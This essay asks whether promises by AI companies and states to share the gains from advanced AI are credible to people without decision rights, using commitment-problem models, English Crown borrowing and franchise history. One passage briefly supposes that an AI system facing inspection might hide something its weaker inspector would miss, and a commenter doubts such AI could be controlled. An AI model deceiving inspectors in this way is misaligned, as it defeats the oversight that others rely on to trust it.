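# Can promises to share the benefits of advanced AI be trusted by people who have no say over it?

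## A share of the gains in place of a say

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), benefit sharing means giving other people or countries some of the gains from the technology, in the form of money, access to AI systems, or the means to build them. Leading developers include this idea in their stated goals. The first principle in the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is "broadly distributed benefits", and Google DeepMind says its mission is to ensure that AI "benefits everyone", as Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*.

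By late 2026 the promises had gained only a little detail. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX had each pledged or proposed some way of sharing wealth with the public. The companies had not settled how their schemes would work, how open they would be, or who would choose the beneficiaries. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the reporters that Anthropic's pledge was closer to "an intention to do things in the future" than to an act.

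Most of the world is being offered a share of the gains from advanced AI while others make the decisions about it. This may be a good offer, since many people would rather have money than a role in those decisions. But they have to judge it now, before the largest gains arrive, and by the time payment is due, whoever made the promise may be far more powerful than when they made it.

### The common good principle

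The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His "common good principle" holds that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "only for the benefit of all of humanity", and that it should serve moral aims that most people share. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group guide to the book, gives his argument for seeking agreement early, which is that agreement should be easier while nobody knows who will gain most. The drawback is that few people yet take the matter seriously.

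Bostrom imagined that individuals and organisations would adopt the principle voluntarily and states would later write it into law and treaties. A firm might sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away profits above some very high threshold. States might make a similar pact covering any country whose economy grew far larger than all the others. He thought such promises would give humankind a valuable guarantee, "insofar as the commitments could be trusted".

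Bostrom's principle covers who should benefit, but not who should decide. Cullen O'Keefe, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, traced his work on the windfall clause to the principle in a 2019 talk. When asked about international control, he replied that his project had to do with benefits, "which is a bit different from control". He thought control was also worth studying, but separately.

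Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, turn the principle into a moral claim that people hold against the owners of a technology. Everyone, they argue, is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to produce it. They offer five grounds:

- Human rights require certain goods, and technology is often the best way to supply them.
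- Anyone who can do great good at small cost has strong reason to do it.
- Where a person is born is luck, and it should not settle so much of a life.
- Every invention draws on knowledge and labour from all over the world.
- The rules of the world economy are unjust, and those who profit from them owe something to those who lose.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish this entitlement from a right to say how a technology is governed, which they think probably also exists. They leave aside how to deliver the benefits. If they are right, people are owed a share of AI's gains but may still not receive it. In one of their examples, the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, hid their invention of the obstetric forceps for more than three generations while women and babies died for lack of it. In another, Volvo developed the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let every other carmaker use the design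 free.

### A tenant, a landlord and no lease

Suppose a landlord plans to replace an old building with a much more valuable one. He tells his tenant that he alone will choose what to build and when, but that she will get a tenth of the new building's profits. She has no lease, and the town has no court where she could enforce his promise.

The landlord represents a *holder*, a company or state that controls advanced AI and has promised to share its benefits. The tenant represents a *recipient*, the person, group or state promised a share. Her tenth of the profits represents *benefit sharing*. Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing in AI into sharing the resources for building AI (computing power, data, skilled people), access to finished systems, and money. They add that some of this sharing may prove redundant. People in most countries can already use the main chatbots, and markets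 may spread much of the rest. A promise to share matters most for benefits that markets would not deliver, or would deliver too late.

*Decision rights* are a recognised say over how others develop, deploy or restrain AI, such as a vote or a veto. The tenant has none, so she cannot reject the plans or keep the old building standing, however much her promised tenth is worth. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies used the word "democratise" for four different things: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, or its governance. A holder could share profits with the whole world and still decide everything alone. Seger and colleagues give governance precedence because people may want some kinds of AI restricted, and sharing profits gives them no way to say so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once wrote that he wanted the benefits, the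 access and the governance "to be widely and fairly shared", but the pledges of October 2026 were about money.

*Enforcement power* is the ability to make a holder that breaks its promise lose money or something else it values. The tenant has a little of it as long as the landlord needs her rent, since she can stop paying. Once he has knocked the building down, she has no rent to withhold. People can have enforcement power without decision rights, and the reverse. Workers who can strike have enforcement power even if nobody consults them, while a member of an advisory board may speak at every meeting and be unable to make anyone follow the advice.

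An *external check* is any person or body outside the holder that can stop or punish it, such as a court, an electorate or a rival. A town court would be a check on the landlord, and a competing landlord across the street would be a weaker one. A recipient with no strength of her own can still be safe if a check exists and is willing to act on her behalf. That willingness matters a good deal for people in another country.

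### Who promises, and to whom

The holders are the firms leading AI development and the states that host them. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on American policy, treats the two together because both would gain wealth and technological power if progress continues. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as "frontier AI states", with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. The host state is best placed to make a firm keep its word, through taxes, regulation and courts, but it also makes promises of its own. Hembree (2026) reports in *Who Gets the AI Money?* that President Trump has said ordinary Americans should receive part of the money AI brings in.

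The recipients are a much larger and more mixed group. Most accounts start with workers. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worried in *The Windfall Clause* that AI might leave many people unemployable through no fault of their own, because machines would outperform them at every productive task. Citizens of the host states are also recipients, whether or not they lose their jobs.

O'Keefe and colleagues feared that automation would stop poor countries from growing richer the way others have, by industrialising with cheap labour. Dennis and colleagues think most nations are likely to become dependent on foreign AI for growth and public services, with little influence over its development. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI's present course risks excluding billions of people, especially in the "Global Majority", roughly Africa, Asia and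 Latin America. Including them may not end the dependency. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think that sharing AI is most likely to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China, and they note that earlier international schemes in global health and outer space rarely made power more equal.

Some recipients have more influence over the terms than others. An American who dislikes the terms can vote against the politicians who allowed them. One vote has little influence in such a large electorate, but legislators do respond to voters. A Kenyan or a Bolivian has no vote in the United States. China holds no competitive national elections, so even its own citizens can't vote out the politicians responsible.

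The offers already favor voters over everyone else. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI presented its policy ideas as a way of "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone", but the public wealth fund it proposed would go to "every citizen", according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Musk promised one SpaceX share "to every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). These offers need not be cynical. O'Keefe observed in his talk that governments spend taxes mainly on their own voters, and a company seeking goodwill in Washington has the same incentive to favor them.

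### What binds the holders in late 2026

Courts still bind very rich people who own AI companies. In July 2026 a federal judge upheld a verdict that Musk had defrauded Twitter investors, and he could owe up to $2.6 billion in damages (Stan, 2026, *Judge upholds Musk Twitter investor fraud verdict*). Two months earlier, a jury heard and rejected his $150 billion suit against OpenAI over its shift away from its original form (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the plaintiffs were investors in one case and a billionaire in the other. A laid-off clerk or a foreign government would have a harder time showing exactly what a company owed them under a promise to benefit humanity.

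Legislatures can tax the firms, regulate them or take a stake in them, and the firms seem to take that prospect seriously. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things. If so, their motives are less pure, but it also means that legislatures still act as a check on them, because the firms would have no reason to seek protection from a power that no longer mattered.

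Shareholders can vote directors out or sue them, and Anthropic needed its stockholders' approval for the pledge it made in October. But this is an odd check for recipients to rely on, since shareholders do not get the money that is given to the public. The check also depends on the courts. O'Keefe thought one likely failure was that firms would come to serve their insiders, and whether shareholders could then remove the directors would depend on whether the rule of law held up.

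Rivals limit what any one firm can get away with. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". A customer or country that one developer treats badly can turn to another, provided the other is nearly as good. But rivals may not stay that close. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could be close to building stronger versions of itself without human involvement, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A firm that got there well ahead of the others might pull away from them. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but the company chose this restraint and could drop it.

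Very capable AI could weaken several of these checks at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), one contributor warns that early access to superior decision-making tools would probably help dictators hold on to power and leave their opponents little chance of changing the system. O'Keefe described the danger that companies might rise above the law as an open problem for AI governance as a whole, one he did not expect his own project to solve.

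As of December 2026, a world in which nobody can check the holder of advanced AI is still hypothetical. The leading firms answer to courts, investors and governments, and they have close competitors. The scenario is worth examining because the largest promises would have to be kept in similar conditions, after one company or state had grown rich and powerful on an unprecedented scale. A partial loss of checks seems more likely than a complete one. For instance, courts might still protect citizens and shareholders while foreigners have nobody to turn to.

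### Three ways a promise can fail

A company may promise to share the gains from AI only to avoid opposition, without ever intending to pay. Critics suspect AI companies of similar motives. The researcher Gary Marcus, for example, accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control". Such suspicions are easy to raise, but a company can want good publicity and also intend to pay. Recipients can partly test the promise by asking for some of the money now. If the company keeps postponing the first payment, they have a reason to doubt that it will pay.

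Someone who sincerely promises to share the gains may later change their mind or hand control to someone who never made the promise. Chief executives leave, boards turn over and governments lose elections, and their successors may not share their convictions. Company structures change too. In 2019 O'Keefe cited OpenAI as a close parallel to his own proposal, because it had just adopted a "capped-profit" form under which all profits above a certain level would go to its parent nonprofit. By 2026 OpenAI was a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a social good as well as profit, still under the nonprofit's control. To guard against such changes, recipients would want terms that bind whoever is in charge, rather than a promise that depends on one person's character.

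The landlord may also be honest and remain the owner, but have no reason to keep paying. Once the new building is up and the tenant has moved away, he doesn't need her rent, and there is still no court. He can keep her tenth each month without consequence. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion expected holders of AI to act this way. The commenter wrote that everyone would favour the common good principle beforehand, but "once any party gains an advantage they are not likely to share". Volvo shows that this isn't always true, and the landlord might well keep paying out of decency. But the tenant would have only his decency to rely on. Even if he truthfully tells her today that he intends to pay, she will have no way to collect if he later stops.

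## Why a sincere promise can fail when power shifts

Economists and political scientists would say the landlord and his tenant have a *commitment problem*. Both would gain from a deal, but one cannot assure the other that he will keep it later.

He needs her to leave quietly, so there is a deal they both prefer to a long quarrel. But she has to move out first, while he does his part over the years that follow. Her move is also a *power shift*, a change in relative strength that removes his reason to keep his promise. If she sees this coming, she will refuse to leave, and he will lose the building he would honestly have shared with her.

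The problem therefore hurts an honest landlord too. He would be better off if a court could force him to pay, because then the person he promised to pay would believe him. He needs a *credible commitment*, a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will still be in his interest or because he will be unable to break it.

### The holder's sum

A small made-up model shows how a holder's decision to pay depends on the recipients' power. The holder owes a transfer every year, and each year it can either pay or stop for good. Its decision depends on five quantities:

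- T is the yearly transfer.
- L is the yearly loss that a default could bring on the holder, through fines, strikes, lost customers or anything else, starting the year after.
- p is the probability that this loss comes at all.
- A is the yearly value that the holder itself puts on the recipients' gain, whether from sympathy, conscience or pride.
- δ (delta) is the weight it gives to next year's money relative to this year's. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents now.

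With this discounting, a dollar a year forever, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). By stopping, the holder saves T/(1 − δ). It gives up A/(1 − δ), the value it placed on the recipients' gain. It also faces an expected penalty of δpL/(1 − δ), where the extra δ appears because the penalty starts a year late. It keeps paying as long as the saving is no larger than the two costs together:

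T/(1 − δ) ≤ A/(1 − δ) + δpL/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) leaves a simpler rule:

T ≤ A + δpL

Let T be $10 billion and p one half. The holder pays whenever the right-hand side comes to at least 10.

| Situation | δ | L | A | A + δpL | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients can hurt it badly | 0.9 | 40 | 0 | 18 | pays |
| Their power has shrunk | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | defaults |
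| Same, but it cares about them | 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 10.5 | pays |
| It cares, and they have no power | 0.9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | defaults |
| They can hurt it, but it needs cash now | 0.4 | 40 | 0 | 8 | defaults |

The holder has the same character in the first two rows, but it pays when L is 40 and stops when L is 10. The break-even point is a little over 22. In the third row, the holder has just enough goodwill to keep paying. If the transfer were a share of profits and grew from 10 to 11, this holder would stop. If no one had any power to enforce the promise, A would have to reach 10 for the holder to keep paying, meaning it would have to value the recipients' gain as highly as the money it hands over.

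The holder may also stop sharing before the recipients become weak. Suppose L is 40 this year and everyone knows it will be 10 from next year on. The penalty for stopping today starts next year, when L will be only 10, so a holder with no goodwill stops today.

This very simple model leaves out partial defaults, late payments and renegotiation, which are how many real promises fail. It treats the holder as a single person with fixed feelings, but a real holder may get a new chief executive with a different A. The modeled holder cannot spend money to make L or p smaller, say by lobbying or finding new suppliers. It also values an extra billion dollars as much when it is enormously rich as when it is poor, which probably makes it too stingy. The recipients only react, but in practice they might see a power shift coming and use their strength while they still have it.

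### Bargains that collapse before anyone breaks them

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon considered the case where the weakening side can act first. War is destructive, so two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Leaders hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. They may also agree on everything, including who would win, and still be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement.

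He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings often keep people honest, because a cheat can expect retaliation next time. They don't help here, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly will be dead and unable to retaliate.

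Fearon's account of preventive war is closer to the landlord's case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute a territory worth 1 a year. Both discount the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, so owning the territory forever is worth 10. Each state would lose 1 by fighting, whoever won, and the winner would keep the whole territory. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war today and an 80% chance from next year on.

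If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5. A permanent split that gave it 55% of the territory would be worth 5.5 to it and 4.5 to the rising state, which could expect only 3 from a war, so both would prefer the split to fighting. But next year the declining state would get just 1 from fighting, so the rising state could demand and get 90% of the territory. The declining state therefore attacks now, because even if the rising state handed over the whole territory for this one year, the declining state would get 1 now and 0.9 from all later years together, a total of 1.9, against 5 from a war.

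In general, let w₁ and w₂ be the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c the declining state's cost of war. In Fearon's model the declining state attacks when

δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01. Fearon stresses that the distrust comes "from the situation" and doesn't require either state to be greedy or to misjudge the other. He also points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, not a later attack.

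Most recipients of AI benefits can't start a war, so when power shifts, the holder just stops sharing the benefits. But some recipients can act before they lose their power. A legislature that expects to lose its hold over a firm can tax or restrict the firm now, even if both would have preferred a deal under which the firm grew and shared its gains. States can go to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk that a state about to fall behind would strike first.

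Fearon also describes a way out. A rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, which may save it from attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, a practice diplomats called "compensation".

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in coups, civil wars, revolutions and fights over government agencies. In each case, people divide a stream of benefits, none of them can bind themselves to future divisions, and each can use some form of force to lock in a share, though doing so destroys part of the total. The side that is weak now but will soon be strong has to offer the other side enough to keep it from using force now. It can offer everything available today, but for later years it can credibly promise only what is left after it takes what it could by then win by force.

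Powell puts this into a formula. Let B be the value of the whole stream, and M₁ and M₂ what the rising and the declining side could each secure by force. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the territorial example, the shift is 0.9 × 7 − 3, or 3.3, and the saving is 10 − 8, or 2. The most generous offer that the rising state would later keep is worth 3.7 to its rival, which can get 5 by fighting. If power shifted more slowly, the same two states could live in peace. Promises about AI likewise depend on how fast power shifts, as well as how much. If the holder of advanced AI gains power relative to everyone else over thirty years, there is time to adjust the terms along the way, but there may not be if the same shift takes a single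 year.

Better information would not solve this commitment problem. Powell notes that after a few years of civil war, each side usually knows the other's strength and tactics well, yet they keep fighting. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. He sees something similar in the 1930s, when Britain moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. By the same logic, a holder of advanced AI could open its accounts and let outsiders interview its directors, and the recipients might be convinced of its good intentions but have no more reason to expect it to keep its promise after power shifts.

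### Nobody above the ruler

The Coase theorem once gave economists grounds for more optimism. It holds that if people can bargain freely and enforce what they agree, they will reach an efficient arrangement no matter who starts with which rights. Under those conditions, a factory and a laundry will settle on the cheapest way to deal with the factory's smoke, and the law decides only who pays whom. In the political version of the theorem, whoever holds power should choose the policies that make the country richest, since a larger total leaves more for everyone, including the ruler.

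If that were right, people could safely let a capable holder develop AI in whatever way produced the most wealth and bargain over the shares. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), argues that such bargaining fails because those who hold political power can't commit to their future actions. A court can enforce a deal between the factory and the laundry, but no outside agency has the force to hold rulers to an agreement. So rulers keep bad policies and institutions that serve them, even where a better arrangement could in principle compensate them and leave everyone richer.

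In a laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem* found that groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to make binding commitments, even when doing so meant handing some political power to someone else. However, the experiment had someone to enforce its rules, which real rulers do not have.

Technology might conceivably supply the missing enforcer. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how advanced AI systems might bind themselves to one another. They could let others inspect their inner workings, or jointly build a more capable arbitrator to check what each of them intends. Both are harder to carry out when the parties are very unequal. Before an inspection, a system might set up something in its surroundings that a weaker inspector would probably miss. An arbitrator would have to stay well ahead of everyone it judged, at great expense.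 A dominant holder would have to let others help build something more capable than its own best system, and it might refuse for the same reasons the others wanted the arbitrator.

### How England's Crown became a good borrower

Rulers have sometimes managed to bind themselves anyway, and the best-known case concerns government debt. A king who borrows money is in the landlord's position. He receives the loan first and repays later, and he controls the courts. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), a paper that set off decades of argument, describes the Stuart kings of the early seventeenth century as borrowing under threat and repaying when it suited them. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest, kept the principal and forced the lenders to renew the loan. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8%, and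 the lenders didn't get their money back until 1628.

The Crown broke other promises too. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. Judges who ruled against the Crown could lose their posts, as two chief justices did.

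A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, and North and Weingast accept that this often worked. It failed in two kinds of circumstances, both of which appear in the model above. A king fighting for survival cares little about next decade's credit, so his δ drops, as in the table's last row. A king who finds a second source of money no longer needs the first, so L falls. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

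In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters removed James II and put William and Mary on the throne on new conditions. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament, where many of the country's wealth holders sat. Parliament alone could raise new taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit spending. The king lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 much of the lending went through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments at once if the government had stopped paying it.

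The threat of removal backed all this, since Parliament's side had executed one king and driven out another within forty years. But William also gained from the bargain, because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still want to keep it after making it.

Lenders responded by lending the government far more at lower interest rates, presumably because they had come to expect repayment. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, about 40% of national income. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

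Historians have disputed how much of this the events of 1688 explain. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarizes the objections that the most important reforms had come piecemeal before the revolution, and that neither interest rates nor the protection of property improved sharply after it. North and Weingast's own figures show the government still paying 14% interest in March 1694, more than five years after the revolution. The 2012 article defends the idea of a watershed but credits a different set of constitutional reforms. So the timing is less clear-cut than the original account suggests, and it is still unclear which reform was responsible.

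The lenders did not rely on the king's character. People with interests like theirs could veto changes to the loans, and the lenders could refuse him the next loan he wanted. Few of his other subjects had such protection. The duties that paid the interest on the debt raised the price of everyday goods for people who had no vote and had lent the king nothing.

### Why the rich gave up votes

In the nineteenth century, Europe's ruling classes faced a similar choice. They extended the vote to much poorer men, who would predictably use it to tax them. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson set out to explain why. If the rich feared an uprising, they could have handed out money and kept power.

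*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models a society with a rich ruling elite and a poor majority. In most years the poor are too disorganised to rebel, but each year there is a probability q that they get an opening, perhaps after a lost war or a bad harvest. A revolt at such a time always succeeds and takes everything from the rich. It also destroys part of the country's wealth, so the poor would rather accept a deal if it were good enough.

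Each year goes as follows:

1. Everyone sees whether a revolt is possible.
2. The elite either extends the franchise for good or keeps power and sets a tax that pays for transfers to the poor.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax themselves.

Taxes have a ceiling, because above some rate people would move their work out of the taxable economy. The elite chooses a tax of zero in years without a threat, but will pay up to the ceiling to save itself in a dangerous year. It can't commit to paying after the danger has passed, and the poor know this. In *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, Acemoglu (2026) makes the same assumption in its starkest form, which is that the poor have no influence except through the threat of revolution.

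In an invented example, the largest possible transfer is worth 10 a year to the poor, and a revolt is worth 60. With the same discounting as before, the poor would get a total value of 100 if they had the vote, because they would collect the transfer every year. If the elite keeps power, they get 10 now and 10 in each later year that brings a new threat, which is worth 10 + 90q, where q is the chance of a threat in any year. When threats appear in six years out of ten, the total is 64, so transfers are enough to prevent a revolt. When threats appear in one year out of ten, the total is only 19. Promising more transfers doesn't help, because everyone expects the elite to pay in only one year out of ten, whatever it says. The elite then has to hand over the power to set taxes to prevent a revolt.

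This argument implies that a poor population that poses a constant threat may never get the vote. The elite can buy off the poor each year, and the poor can trust that next year's payment will come because they will still be a threat. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement. Its rulers built an early welfare state and kept their power until 1918. Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the vote sooner.

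In the model, greater inequality also makes money a poorer substitute for votes, because people have more to gain from a revolt. South Korea and Taiwan, facing a communist threat after the Second World War, instead gave out land early and stayed undemocratic for decades. South Korea redistributed half of all its farmland. Because the farmers owned their land, they didn't have to trust anyone to keep paying them.

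*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson had to correct the model's main proposition in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). That proposition sets the value of q at which the elite switches from giving money to extending the vote. A clean dividing line is too simple because, when threats are neither frequent nor rare, the poor might accept money this year if they expected to get the vote at the next threat. In the example above, with a threat one year in ten, even that prospect would be worth only about 57 to them, which is less than a revolt. So a rare enough threat does still push the elite towards extending the vote.

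The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back once the poor have it. But France restored universal male suffrage in 1849 and took the vote from 2.8 million men the next year, so those in power can break a promise of the vote too.

### Riots, reforms and rival explanations

Acemoglu and Robinson draw most of their evidence from Britain, which extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The first reform followed two decades of unrest, from machine-breaking in 1811 to the Swing Riots of farm labourers in 1830. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but a calmer House of Commons saw no need. A sharp economic downturn followed, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. The Reform Act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

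Germany became a full democracy after its army collapsed in 1918. Sweden did so the same year, amid an economic crisis and mass protests that its upper classes took for the start of a revolution. In all four countries, governments began to redistribute more once the poor could vote. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

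One prominent piece of this evidence is an inaccurate quotation. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, as telling Parliament in 1831 that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, Osborne (2017) found that the quotation joins two statements from different occasions. The line about revolution comes from a speech of November 1830, before there was a reform bill. Osborne argues that, in context, Grey meant a drastic change to the electoral system, such as votes for all men, and hoped that a modest reform would make people stop asking for drastic change. Aidt and Franck also open their study of the 1832 reform with the quotation and place it in the House of Commons, although Grey sat in the House of Lords.

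The riots still happened, and a government that offers a small reform to prevent a larger one is giving way to pressure. But according to Osborne, Grey was worried about demands for the vote, which are less frightening than an armed uprising. Scholars have long disputed how close Britain came to revolution. Dasgupta and Ziblatt contrast two views of how its franchise grew, one that it happened with unusually little upheaval and the other that crises and the fear of revolt drove it.

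Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three other explanations, and they accept that each probably played some part:

- **Changed values.** After the Enlightenment, the rich may have come to find it unjust that most people had no vote. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the relevant books had circulated all over Europe for decades, which leaves it unclear why the Swedish and German elites took so much longer to be persuaded.
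- **Party competition.** Politicians may have hoped for the gratitude of new voters. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli carried the 1867 Act and lost the election of 1868. His Act also added far more voters in the towns, where his party was weak, than in the countryside, where it was strong.
- **Middle-class ambition.** A middle class with a shaky hold on power might have brought in the workers as allies against the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign of this in Britain, where many politicians feared that democracy would mean "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

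The first of these matters most for promises about AI because it implies that A was large. If the rich shared power out of conviction, a holder might share money out of conviction too. Acemoglu and Robinson do credit changed values with one great extension of the franchise, the vote for British women after the First World War. They explain this partly by its low cost, since women's votes were not expected to move much money from rich to poor. In the model's terms, T was small, so a little goodwill was enough. Sharing the gains from AI would be expensive if the gains were as large as the companies say, so women's suffrage is an encouraging precedent mainly for the cheaper promises.

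The vote did not guarantee the poor more money either. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), looked at many more countries and found no uniform fall in inequality after democratisation. Inequality tended to rise where land ownership was very unequal or where the economy had moved well beyond farming. The vote gave the poor a chance to claim a share, but what they got still depended on who else had influence.

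Some of the people left out of the 1832 reform understood their position well. A November 1831 article in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, describes an imaginary rich man who owes a sovereign each to twenty men with no legal means of collecting (reprinted in Osborne). They pester him together until he gives in. He could easily pay them all, but he picks the five strongest and most influential, pays them in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away from him. The five stood for the middle classes, who were about to get the vote. The Act passed the next year, creating an electorate of 813,000 and leaving some 23 million people without a vote.

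## Whether holders would pay people they no longer need

The 1832 Act left 23 million people without a vote, but the rich still needed them to mine Britain's coal, weave its cloth and serve in its army. Workers later used that dependence to win higher wages and the vote. AI that could do workers' jobs would end that dependence, possibly just when the largest promises to share the gains were due to be kept.

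### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that holders would stop paying. They say governments and large companies look after ordinary people today out of self-interest, because people bring in money, usually through taxes or profits, and affect whether those in power stay there, by voting or threatening revolt. For example, a government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a software company offers its engineers free meals and laundry because a rival would like to hire them.

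Both reasons would weaken if companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can replace human labour throughout the economy. Drago and Laine compare AGI to oil. Developing it takes enormous capital, a few firms and states would control it, and its owners could earn money without a large workforce. They expect roughly this course of events:

1. AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, so companies stop hiring.
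2. Wages dry up, and income tax with them. Governments come to live on taxes from AI firms and the businesses that use AI.
3. Money spent on education or a basic income no longer comes back as revenue. A country that taxes its AI firms to pay for such things may fall behind one that doesn't.
4. People with no income have little to bargain with, while AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones make revolts easier to stop.

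A common objection is that customers will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents may prefer human teachers, but they see no reason why anyone with money would fund the school.

In the payment rule from the previous section, L (the loss that recipients can inflict) falls to almost nothing, so payment depends on A (the holder's goodwill). Drago and Laine assume that A is small. Their argument about incentives is strong, but it can't establish how much holders care about recipients.

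The premise that people will become economically useless is also open to doubt. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that people value them partly because humans provide them. Concertgoers, for example, pay partly to hear human performers, even if robots could play just as well. Performers might therefore keep an income and some bargaining power, though this would mainly help those whom rich people wanted to hear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which humans gradually lose power, notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

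One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* had nearly the opposite complaint, that an AI able to run the whole economy would be too dangerous for anyone to control. If so, the human holders' promises would hardly matter.

### Oil money and Norway

Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Economists call this the "resource curse." The Democratic Republic of the Congo has over $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet in 2024 an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. War and misrule explain much of this. Drago and Laine stress another cause, that a government with income from natural resources has little reason to turn its people into productive taxpayers. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state because it lives on rents from a resource.

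Rentier states differ in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, both had a single autocrat for decades afterwards, and both later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

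Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by rulers' fear, not by the kindness of Oman's sultan. They argue that rulers want to survive, and that a credible threat of revolt led those in most Gulf monarchies, Oman above all, to build welfare states. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Germany. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every threat early. They add that a ruler who has bought people off can later go back to repressing them.

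Norway is a problem for the oil analogy because it shows that a country can live partly on resource money and still do well. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, close to the third that the Congo's government gets from mining. Yet Norway ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, and its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

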